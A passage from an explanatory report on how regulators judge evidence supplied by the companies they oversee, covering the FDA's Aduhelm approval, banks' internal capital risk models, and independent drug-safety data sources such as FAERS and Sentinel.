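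Dickson and colleagues thought Massie was wrong on several points. They argued, for example, that the placebo patients showed no trend over the enrolment period and that he had misread the rules for testing the secondary outcomes. They also combined all four clinical measures across both trials and estimated that the drug slowed decline by 20% (p = 0.0003). That test assumed a correlation of 0.3 between the measures, the bottom of the range they cite (0.3 to 0.6), and a higher figure would have weakened the result.

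However, they also criticised the FDA's clinical reviewers, who favoured approval, for claiming that ENGAGE did not meaningfully detract from EMERGE. They estimated that Biogen had explained less than half of the difference between the trials, and perhaps only a third. This supports Massie's recommendation even if his account of the placebo group was wrong, because asking for a third trial did not require proof that EMERGE was a fluke.

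### How repeated analysis produces false positives

An analyst who keeps looking for a group of patients in whom a drug seems to work will eventually find one, even if the drug is useless. Suppose each analysis has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, and the analyses are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* analyses shows a benefit is then 1 − 0.975ᵏ, which is 12% for five analyses, 22% for ten, 40% for 20 and 72% for 50.

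Post hoc analyses of one trial usually overlap, so the chance of a false positive rises more slowly than this. Biogen's dosing hypothesis was also plausible in itself, and Mallinckrodt and colleagues wrote that they had specified their hypotheses and methods before each analysis where possible. But they investigated four possible explanations, one of which involved nearly 20 patient characteristics, and tried several cut-off points for excluding early patients. A reviewer can reproduce each analysis from patient-level data and still not know how surprising the best result is, because that depends on how many other analyses the company tried or would have tried.

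A new trial would have avoided the problem, because Biogen could have stated in advance that full dosing would slow decline and tested that one claim on new patients.

### The joint working group

The FDA helped Biogen analyse the trial results before reviewing them. At a conference in May 2019, Biogen's head of research described findings from the stopped trials to Billy Dunn, head of the FDA's neuroscience office. At a formal meeting in June, the two sides agreed to study the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them over the following year, at least 66 of which had no official record. Biogen kept the minutes of the joint working group's meetings and sent them to the FDA.

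An FDA record released by the House Oversight Committee lists Massie, the statistical reviewer, among the attendees of the first working-group meeting. In September 2019 he told colleagues that the results did not amount to substantial evidence of effectiveness. The group stopped inviting the statisticians in about October, after they had raised concerns. The FDA's neurologists and Biogen therefore went on developing the case for the drug without the agency staff who were most sceptical of it.

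The FDA's internal review found the collaboration unusual but appropriate, because so many patients lacked an effective treatment. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's, and no approved drug slowed the disease. Agencies also often advise companies on difficult data like this. But Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group, complained that the collaboration had "dangerously compromised the independence and objectivity" of senior FDA staff. The House committees' evidence supports part of that complaint. The FDA had agreed to joint work before anyone knew whether the data could support approval, and Dunn's staff later had to judge an analysis they had helped produce.

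The same closeness affected what the outside experts read. An advisory committee normally receives separate briefing documents from the company and the FDA. For aducanumab, the two wrote a single document, which the FDA had previously done only for cancer drugs. In October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's own section. The statisticians learned of the document two or three days before their comments were due. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reports that the document argued that ENGAGE did not negate the persuasiveness of EMERGE, while the statistical reviewers dissented and called for a new trial. The FDA's internal review later concluded that a joint document had been inappropriate when the agency's own reviewers disagreed.

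### The committee's votes

The committee's 11 voting members met on November 6, 2020, and answered four questions.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed on its own, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small earlier trial provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
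| Given all the evidence, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the main proof of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Members noted that the positive trial was as likely to be the anomaly as the negative one, according to Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing*. They also thought the joint briefing document was biased towards the drug, and they praised the statistical review. The document did not persuade them, mainly because they could read Massie's dissent alongside it.

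### The switch to accelerated approval

The FDA kept considering ordinary approval, which requires evidence that a drug benefits patients. On April 7, 2021, an internal council of senior experts also gave unfavourable feedback. Three weeks later, FDA officials told Biogen that they were considering accelerated approval instead.

Accelerated approval allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real. The pathway can save years when the surrogate is good, but a poor surrogate may leave patients taking an ineffective drug while they wait for the trial.

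For Aduhelm, the surrogate was the reduction of amyloid plaques, which both trials had clearly shown. Most senior officials at a briefing on April 26 supported the change, but the director of biostatistics thought the evidence did not justify any type of approval. The FDA did not ask the advisory committee about the change. At the November meeting, Dunn had told the members that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA had also stated that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on such measures would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

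FDA officials said newer data had changed their view. They cited early trials of two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, and some of those results had not been available in November. Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* called this use of data from two unapproved drugs unusual. This kind of evidence was reasonable to consider, since a surrogate is more credible if it predicts benefits for several drugs.

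But the failure of ENGAGE was evidence against amyloid removal as a surrogate, as well as against the drug. The high dose removed only about 16.5% less amyloid in ENGAGE than in EMERGE. If the benefit had been proportional to amyloid removal, ENGAGE patients should have gained about 0.33 points (0.39 × 0.835). They gained nothing, and the trial's 95% confidence interval excluded a benefit of more than 0.26 points.

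The FDA approved Aduhelm on June 7, 2021, and gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish a confirmatory trial. It approved the drug for Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials had included only patients at an early stage. Biogen's staff had worried about the lack of evidence for other patients, but the House committees found no sign that the company had raised this concern directly with the FDA. The FDA narrowed the label a month later, at Biogen's request and after public criticism.

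### Medicare as a second decision-maker

Three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest within weeks of the approval. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The resignations drew attention to the decision but could not change it. Several large hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer the drug.

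Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, had more power. Once the FDA has allowed a drug to be sold, Medicare decides separately whether paying for it is "reasonable and necessary" for its own patients. Biogen expected Medicare to cover more than 85% of the patients it hoped to treat, at an initial price of $56,000 a year. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies, and in May Biogen said it was dismantling most of its sales operation for the drug. Aduhelm had already sold poorly, bringing in $3 million in 2021, though Biogen had once forecast peak sales of $18 billion a year.

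Medicare relied on the same Biogen trials, but its review was useful because its officials had not spent a year working with the company and were answering a different question. But the limit meant that patients who could not join a study had to go without the drug or pay for it themselves. *Public Policy Should Foster Alzheimer’s Treatment Availability*, a comment on Medicare's draft decision, opposed that decision. Medicare also applied the policy to similar antibodies, which initially restricted access to lecanemab, a drug with better evidence.

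The EMA's drug committee disagreed with the FDA. In December 2021 it recommended refusing approval because the trials' results conflicted and nobody had established that removing amyloid helped patients. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022.

### Investigations and the 2022 law

The House committees published their findings in December 2022, after reviewing more than 500,000 pages. They recommended that the FDA record all its substantive contacts with sponsors, set rules for joint briefing documents and update its Alzheimer's guidance. The FDA's internal review had made similar recommendations about records and joint documents in May 2021, a week before the approval, and the agency was still implementing them in August 2022.

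In September 2022, the health department's inspector general's office reported that 104 drug applications with accelerated approval still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of them had at least one trial running late. In January 2025, the office raised concerns about how the FDA had used accelerated approval for three of the 24 drugs it examined, including Aduhelm.

Congress responded to the delays in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval if they fail to run the trial properly or the drug does not work. These changes shorten the time that a mistaken approval can last, but they do little to stop the FDA from accepting a weak surrogate endpoint.

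### Lecanemab, donanemab and the end of Aduhelm

Later trials of other drugs provided the best defence of the FDA's decision. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab had succeeded in a trial of 1,795 patients. Over 18 months, patients on the drug declined 0.45 points less on the same dementia score than those on placebo, a reduction of 27%. Eli Lilly's donanemab also slowed decline in a large trial. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023 and approved donanemab a year later.

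These results make it more likely that EMERGE's positive result was correct and that amyloid removal has some value as a surrogate. But gantenerumab, another antibody aimed at amyloid, failed in two large trials in November 2022, so the relationship does not hold for every drug. Researchers disagree about whether patients or families would notice a difference of less than half a point on an 18-point scale, and whether it justifies the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. Supporters reply that modestly delaying decline is valuable in a fatal disease and that the benefit may grow with time.

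Even if aducanumab works, the later trials do not show that the FDA had enough evidence in 2021. Lecanemab won full approval after a new trial succeeded on its planned analysis, which is what Massie had wanted from Biogen. Such a trial of aducanumab would have taken years, and many people with early Alzheimer's would have become too ill to benefit in that time. That was a serious argument for approval, but its strength depended on whether the drug worked.

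In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would abandon Aduhelm and concentrate on other Alzheimer's treatments, including lecanemab. It ended the confirmatory trial, which had enrolled about 1,000 patients, and gave up the drug's licence later that year. Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* links to a report that Biogen faced calls to publish the data from the unfinished trial. Because the trial ended early, it could not settle whether EMERGE's or ENGAGE's result was correct.

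## Banks' own risk models as the basis of capital rules

Bank supervisors rarely have a fixed benchmark for a bank's internal model, because the bank revises the model over the years while its output continues to set the capital requirement. When Biogen defended Aduhelm with post hoc analysis, by contrast, the FDA's statisticians could compare that analysis with the one the company had planned. If a bank's capital requirement turns out to be too low, the bank may have made an honest mistake, or it may have preferred a model that gave a low number. Either leaves the bank short of capital, but better data will correct only the honest mistake.

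Colliard proposed telling the two apart by checking whether banks are more optimistic when they have more to gain from it. Researchers have mainly tested this on loans made since about 2007, when banks in many countries began using their own estimates to set capital for ordinary lending. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors relied on banks' models mainly for trading, and the best-documented failure of that period, at UBS, looks more like a mistake.

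### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects to exceed with only a small, stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. VaR does not measure how much more the bank could lose on those days, so two portfolios could both have a VaR of $10 million even if a very bad day would cost $11 million on one and $500 million on the other.

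Banks usually estimate VaR from past market prices. A bank might take the price changes on each of the last 500 trading days, calculate what each would do to its current portfolio, and find the loss it would have exceeded on only five of those days. If markets were calm throughout that period, the estimate will be low even if the bank calculates it correctly. If prices then start to move three times as much, the true VaR will be about three times the estimate.

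In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards for national authorities to adopt, agreed to let banks use their own value-at-risk (VaR) models to calculate capital for trading risk. A bank had to hold capital of at least three times its average ten-day VaR over the previous 60 trading days. The multiplier of three left a margin for errors in the models. Banks could estimate ten-day VaR by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, so a one-day VaR averaging $10 million gave a ten-day VaR of about $32 million and a capital requirement of about $95 million.

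### Backtesting

Supervisors check VaR models by backtesting, which means comparing past estimates with what happened next. Under the 1996 rule, a bank counts the days, out of 250 trading days (about a year), on which it lost more than its one-day VaR. These days are called exceptions, and an accurate model should produce 2.5 of them on average. The multiplier stays at three for up to four exceptions, rises to 3.4 at five and reaches four at ten, when the supervisor should also make the bank improve its model.

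Backtesting is not very precise. A bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates its VaR by 10% should expect about 4.5 exceptions and has a 52% chance of staying at four or fewer. It would then hold 10% less capital than it should and face no penalty.

The higher multiplier is not enough to deter a large understatement. A bank that reported half its true VaR would have about 30 exceptions a year and a multiplier of four. Its capital requirement would then be twice its true VaR, a third less than the three times it would face if it reported accurately, so the supervisor would have to reject the model.

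Bank data suggest that these penalties are too weak. *Banks Next Top Model* uses reports from 2002 to 2019 by 17 American, Canadian and European banks, and finds that banks that had underreported more in the past were less likely to report switching to a model that required more capital. In 2013 the United States changed its rules to capture trading risk better. US banks then reported 35% less risk, and their underreporting rose by 50%. The sample is small, and the data come from the banks' own disclosures.

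*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, found that large banks had more exceptions in the quarter after their equity fell. Banks may have reported lower VaR when they were short of capital, but volatile markets could also explain the pattern, because they reduce equity and cause exceptions at the same time. The study also found that banks underreported more when they were close to the number of exceptions at which penalties begin, which volatility explains less easily.

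### UBS's mortgage losses

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, largely on securities backed by US mortgages. The Swiss regulator, the Federal Banking Commission, first had UBS investigate itself, using a detailed questionnaire, and then made its own inquiries. The commission's report, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), confirmed the bank's account in all important respects.

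About half the losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool mortgage-backed securities and divide the income into slices. The lowest slice takes the first losses, and the top slice, called super senior, takes the last. UBS assembled CDOs and sold most of the slices, but few investors wanted the super senior ones because they paid so little interest. UBS kept those, and held about $50 billion of them by the time the crisis began.

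UBS's risk managers relied heavily on the slices' AAA credit ratings and treated the slices much like AAA bonds issued by a company or government, although losses on a CDO can wipe out the lower slices quickly and then reach the top. UBS also bought protection on many of them. One type of hedge covered losses only up to 2–4% of a holding's value, or $20 million to $40 million on $1 billion, but the bank's reports to senior management left out hedged positions. Staff regarded the holdings as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to VaR. UBS therefore needed little capital for them, and most of its business lines had no limit on the holdings' face value that might have drawn attention to the total.

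UBS's VaR and stress tests used five years of data from a period of relatively positive growth, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on the bank's report to shareholders. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS had considered harsher assumptions for its risk simulations but discarded them as unrealistic. UBS had also assumed that it could sell another large portfolio of highly rated securities within a month at an acceptable price, which proved impossible once the crisis began.

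The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. UBS kept adding super senior slices in the second quarter of 2007, and managers considered asking for higher risk limits to hold more. The bank's analysts had published warnings about subprime mortgages, but even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. This suggests a genuine mistake, though the regulator relied partly on UBS's own investigation. Incentives may also have made the mistake more likely; Swissinfo's *UBS report details bank's failings* notes that the bank itself blamed an imbalanced pay system and a culture of maximising revenue.

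In 2008 UBS removed its US mortgage exposures from its daily VaR calculation. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank's explanation that VaR was not "an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions". VaR was also an inadequate measure of those risks before the crisis, when the low VaR figure helped keep the bank's capital requirement down.

### The SEC programme and Bear Stearns

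Until 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities industry, required investment banks' brokerage firms to deduct a fixed percentage from the value of each security when they calculated their capital. That year it allowed the largest firms to use their own models instead, if their parent companies accepted SEC supervision. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined this voluntary programme.

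Bear Stearns nearly ran out of cash in March 2008 and agreed to a takeover by JPMorgan Chase, with financial support from the Federal Reserve. That September, a report by the SEC's inspector general, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*, found that Bear had met the SEC's capital requirements. It also found that SEC staff had known about Bear's concentration in mortgage securities, heavy borrowing and shortcomings in its risk models, but had not made it reduce those risks. Bear had too few people to review its models and had not kept them up to date as the housing market worsened.

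The SEC division in charge disputed the findings. The collapse also does not prove that Bear's capital figure was wrong, because a bank with adequate capital can fail if its lenders all withdraw at once. The inspector general's stronger criticism is that the SEC did not act on other warnings, much as the FAA kept the 737 MAX flying after estimating that there would be 15 more crashes.

The SEC closed the programme the day after the report came out. By then Lehman had failed, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

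### The Basel II formula for loans

The Basel II rules that let banks use their own estimates to set capital for ordinary loans were only just coming into force, and did not cause UBS's losses or Bear's collapse. Under documents published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), banks could use a simpler version from the end of 2006, in which they estimated only how likely each borrower was to default. In the advanced version, available a year later, banks also estimated how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted.

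The bank supplies the estimates, but the regulators wrote the formula that turns them into a capital requirement. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives it for a loan to a company as:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

The table defines the terms and gives their values for two loans to large companies. The 45% loss and 2.5-year maturity are the standard values in the simpler version.

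| Term | Meaning | Safer loan | Riskier loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Probability that the borrower defaults within a year | 1% | 2% |
| LGD | Loss given default, the share of the loan lost if the borrower defaults | 45% | 45% |
| R | Correlation, or how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy | 0.193 | 0.164 |
| M | Maturity of the loan in years | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| b | Maturity adjustment, (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)² | 0.137 | 0.111 |
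| N, G | The standard normal distribution function and its inverse | | |
| K | Capital required, as a share of the loan | 7.39% | 9.19% |

The formula itself sets the asset correlation, R, which falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest as the probability of default, PD, rises: R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)).

The part of the formula inside N estimates what share of borrowers would default in a terrible year. The Committee chose 99.9% confidence, so a bank should lose more than its capital only once in 1,000 years. In such a year, 14.0% of borrowers with a normal default probability of 1% would default, and the bank would lose 45% of what they owed, or 6.31% of the loans. The bank is supposed to cover its average loss of 0.45% (1% × 45%) from provisions and income, so the formula subtracts this, leaving 5.86%. The maturity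 adjustment then raises the requirement to 7.39%.

For the riskier loan, the same steps give a default rate of 19.0%, a loss of 8.56%, and 7.66% after subtracting the average loss of 0.9%. The final capital requirement is 9.19%. On €100 million of loans, a bank that reports a default probability of 1% when the true figure is 2% therefore holds €7.39 million of capital instead of €9.19 million, a shortfall of €1.8 million, or about 20%.

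Understating the probability of default by a given amount reduces a bank's capital requirement more when the borrower is safer, because the requirement rises most steeply at low probabilities. Reporting 0.38% for borrowers whose true probability is 0.54% reduces the requirement by about €0.9 million on €100 million of loans. That is half the reduction in the first example, from an understatement less than a sixth as large.

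### German banks' estimates and actual defaults

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares German banks' risk estimates with what happened to the loans, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach. They moved their loans to it in stages over about five years, as supervisors approved each model. During that time, these banks estimated default probabilities for all their corporate loans, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for the loans they had already moved.

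The table shows the average default probability the 45 banks reported and the share of loans that defaulted over the following year.

| Year | Estimate set capital: predicted | Actual | Estimate did not set capital: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
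| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |
| All years | 1.76% | 2.59% | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The banks underpredicted defaults every year, by between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points, on loans where their estimates affected capital, and slightly overpredicted them on loans where the estimates did not. This gap continued after the economy recovered. A recession could explain underprediction in 2008, but it should have affected both groups of loans.

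The two groups contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of the banks in the same year. A default probability applies to the company rather than the loan, so the two banks should have reported similar figures. The bank whose estimate affected its capital reported a probability 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's.

The gap was also larger where banks had more to gain. Banks with less capital and banks that earned more of their income from lending reported lower default probabilities for the same company in the same year. For the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest reported risk, where a small understatement reduces required capital the most, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, but 0.53% did.

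Random errors in a bank's estimates could explain some of the gap among the safest-rated loans in the last comparison, but not the whole pattern. With such errors, the loans a bank rates safest will include many that it rated too safe by accident. But the loans it rates riskiest should then default less often than predicted, and they defaulted about 20% more often than predicted.

Behn and colleagues calculated that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans. The loans rated safest accounted for €24.4 billion of that. Banks that adopted the model-based approach increased their lending by about 9% compared with those that did not. Some borrowers will have benefited, but Behn and colleagues do not weigh that benefit against the risk from banks having less capital.

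### Evidence from other countries

Matthew Plosser and João Santos made a similar comparison in the United States in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018). They studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The gap was wider for large, risky and opaque loans. The risk estimates of banks with less capital were also less closely related to the loans' interest rates, which suggests they contained less information about risk.

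In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2014), Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche studied 115 banks in 21 countries and found that risk-weighted assets fell as a share of total assets after supervisors approved the use of the banks' own models. The fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks and where supervision was weak.

This is less direct evidence than the loan-by-loan comparisons, because a bank's average risk weight can also fall when it moves to safer assets. The Basel Committee also intended banks that adopted the models to need slightly less capital, to offset the cost of adopting them. In the German data, however, this intended discount was small. Loans outside the model-based approach had an average risk weight of 61.6%, and the Basel formula would have lowered this to 59.0% using the banks' own estimates. Loans under the model-based approach averaged 49.0%.

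### Innocent explanations

Banks could unintentionally underpredict defaults if borrowers went to whichever bank had the most optimistic model. Suppose five banks estimate a company's default probability at 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%, and the true probability is 2%. Their estimates are right on average, but the bank that estimates 1% can offer the best terms and is likely to win the loan, in which case only its estimate enters the register.

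The German results are partly consistent with this. When banks moved existing loans to the model-based approach, their estimates did not fall significantly. But by 2010, estimates for new loans, issued in the year after the 2007 reform, fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans issued in the year before it. A bank that wanted to avoid attention might also produce this pattern, since a supervisor could easily notice a sudden drop in the estimates for existing loans.

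Interest rates are the best evidence that the banks knew about the risk. Banks charged 8.8% on average on the model-based loans and 7.9% on the others, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed a borrower was safer would not normally charge it more. But the researchers had to infer interest rates from companies' accounts and loan balances, and the same-company comparison used only 1,677 observations. The higher rates might also reflect that these borrowers were more likely to default together in bad times. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the model-based loans defaulted more often in both the downturn and the recovery.

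Supervisors' rules may have contributed as well. Staff could override a model's estimate, but frequent overrides would attract the supervisor's attention, so a bank might have kept a poor estimate and adjusted the interest rate to match the real risk. Rigid rules were probably not the main problem, though, because loans under the advanced version of the rules, which gave banks more freedom to make their own estimates, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the simpler version.

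Behn and colleagues say they are not suggesting outright fraud. A bank can get a low risk estimate by leaving out an unfavourable opinion of a company's managers or by choosing the more flattering of two defensible methods, without anyone involved thinking of it as cheating. The results fit Colliard's account of banks choosing among plausible models better than they fit random error, but they do not show what any particular bank intended.

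### Why supervisors missed the gap

Supervisors had to approve hundreds of models, and a large bank could have more than 100, with thousands of parameters. They also examined the models one at a time, which makes bias hard to detect. Suppose a bank has 500 loans with a reported default probability of 1% and a true one of 2%. The supervisor expects five defaults, but there will be ten on average. If it challenges the model only when an accurate model would produce that many defaults less than 5% of the time, it needs to see at least ten. It then has about a 54% chance of catching the problem in a given year, and a lower chance in practice because defaults tend to cluster in recessions. Researchers who pooled every bank's loans could see the bias much more clearly.

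Supervisors have since put more effort into checking banks' models. In 2017 the European Central Bank, which by then supervised many of the banks in the German study, began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. International regulators also agreed to limit how far banks' own models can reduce their capital requirements.

Supervisors could go further and supply the models themselves. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, since banks would adapt to whatever model the regulator used. A bank could no longer choose a method that understated its risk, but it would still supply much of the information about its borrowers, and it could seek out borrowers whose risk the official model underestimated.

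Interest rates might be a more useful check. A bank has a strong commercial reason to get them right, because it loses money if it charges risky borrowers too little, but German supervisors did not see the rates on individual loans. If supervisors had this data, they could question a bank that charged a company more than other banks did while reporting a lower probability of default. Banks might respond by moving some of the charge into fees, so supervisors would need data on fees too.

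## Data that does not depend on the company: adverse event reports, Sentinel and accident investigation

An independent data channel is a source of evidence that the regulated company does not collect, filter or transmit. Interest rates could help supervisors check banks' risk models, but they are not an independent channel, because supervisors would still have to get them from the banks. To test whether a source is independent, a regulator can ask who records the event, who decides which records matter and who sends them on. A company that controls only the last step can still delay or lose the evidence.

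The table applies this test to the main sources in medicine and aviation.

| Source | Who collects | Who filters | Who transmits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a drug's side effect, sent through the manufacturer | Patient or doctor notices the harm; company writes it up | Company | Company |
| The same report, sent straight to the FDA | Patient or doctor | Patient or doctor | Patient or doctor |
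| Sentinel, the FDA's system for searching medical records | Insurers and health systems | FDA and its contractor, who design the search | Insurers and health systems |
| Flight recorder | Equipment on the aircraft | Accident investigators | Accident investigators |
| Confidential safety report to NASA | Pilot or other aviation worker | The same person, then NASA's analysts | NASA |

These sources can reveal harms that are too rare to appear in a trial. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Among a million users, there would be about 100 cases. But regulators get this evidence only after people have taken the drug. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* cites a count in which 71 of 222 new treatments approved by the FDA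 between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a boxed warning or an official safety communication. The median time from approval to the event was 4.2 years.

### Adverse event reports

The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) is a database of suspected harms from drugs. Anyone can submit a report without proving that the drug caused the harm. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. They must do so within 15 days if the event is serious and not listed on the drug's label, as *Adverse events associated with use of immunoglobulin in pediatric patients* explains. They send other reports quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that.

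Nearly all adverse event reports reach the FDA through manufacturers. Manufacturers sent 97% of the 1,289,133 reports the agency received in 2014, according to FDA's *Reports Received and Reports Entered into FAERS by Year* (2015). The other 34,246 came directly from the public or health workers. The direct share fell from 4.5% in 2006 to 2.7% in 2014 as the total grew.

Yet people outside the companies notice most of the harms. *Population-scale identification of differential adverse events before and during a pandemic* sorted about 3.7 million reports by who originally made them. Consumers made 55%, physicians 16%, pharmacists 8% and lawyers 3%. Many of these people probably contacted the manufacturer, which then forwarded the report.

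FAERS therefore fails most of the independence test, even though the observations usually come from outside the company. The company classifies each event, and its classification determines whether the FDA receives the report within 15 days or perhaps a year later. The company can also fail to process reports at all. In 2012 European regulators disclosed that Roche had not properly evaluated about 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme, including about 15,000 reports of deaths. They learned of the backlog only because they had inspected the company. The patients' illnesses may have caused many of the deaths, and the regulators later concluded that the lapse did not change the balance of benefits and risks for Roche's drugs.

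Reports can also lose information when they pass through companies. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions by Consumers*, which used databases from two high-income countries, found that reports sent straight to regulators were more complete than those sent through companies.

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Adding rigor to the adverse event reporting process* (2012) calls it widely accepted that the FDA hears of only about 10% of them, but cites no study for the figure. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir gives a better estimate, finding that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. The National Academies point to the work involved in reporting, since a clinician has to suspect the drug, remember how to report the reaction and find time to fill in the form.

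The FDA cannot tell from the reports how common a side effect is, because it does not know how many people took the drug or what share of the harms were reported. Suppose 2 million people take an old drug and 200,000 take a new one, and each drug harms one user in 1,000, so the old drug harms 2,000 people and the new one 200. If doctors report 5% of the harms from the old drug but 50% of those from the new one, the FDA gets 100 reports about each. Dividing by the number of users would make the new drug look ten times as dangerous, even though the risk is the same. The FDA can still use FAERS to notice a possible harm, but it needs another source to measure how common that harm is.

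### Vioxx

The case for a source of data independent of the company became much stronger after Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in the United States in May 1999. Merck had designed Vioxx to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and tested this in the VIGOR trial, in which about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, one of the older drugs. Vioxx patients had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The journal article on the trial, published in November 2000, counted only 17 of the 20, though the FDA had the full figure.

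Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. VIGOR could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA added information on heart risks to the label in April 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues looked for an answer in the records of Kaiser Permanente, which insures and treats its members. They followed about 1.4 million Californians who had taken Vioxx or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001, and found 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death. The odds of these events were 59% higher for patients on Vioxx than for those on Celebrex, a similar drug. At high doses of Vioxx they were about 3.6 times as high, though that estimate was imprecise. Naproxen users were no safer than people who had stopped taking such painkillers, which contradicted Merck's explanation.

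Graham presented these findings in August 2004, and later told a Senate committee that FDA managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions. Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, after more than five years on the market, but it acted on its own trial rather than on the Kaiser study. In that trial, patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as patients on a placebo. The Kaiser records that Graham used ended in 2001, so much of the evidence existed almost three years before the withdrawal, but nobody had a routine way of looking for it.

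### How Sentinel works

In 2007 Congress required the FDA to build a system that could search such records, covering at least 100 million people. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* links this requirement to a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the FDA relied heavily on sponsors to tell it about safety problems. The system, Sentinel, began operating at full scale in 2016.

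The FDA uses Sentinel to answer questions about a drug without involving its manufacturer. Insurers and health systems, including Aetna, Humana and Kaiser Permanente, keep their own medical records and convert them to a common format, so that prescriptions and diagnoses are recorded the same way everywhere. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's operations centre, led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, sends each of them the same program. They run it on their own data and return only summary results, which the centre combines.

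Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) reports that 128.7 million people were enrolled and still adding data in April 2024. The system also held 371 million patient identifiers, more than the US population, presumably because people who change insurers can appear more than once. The FDA publishes the results and the code for the analyses that estimate a drug's effects, so outside researchers can repeat those analyses on other data. Companies can also use similar records. *Active Safety Surveillance Using Real‐World Evidence (ASSURE) Implementation* describes a system that Johnson & Johnson modelled partly on Sentinel.

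### A query about dabigatran and bleeding

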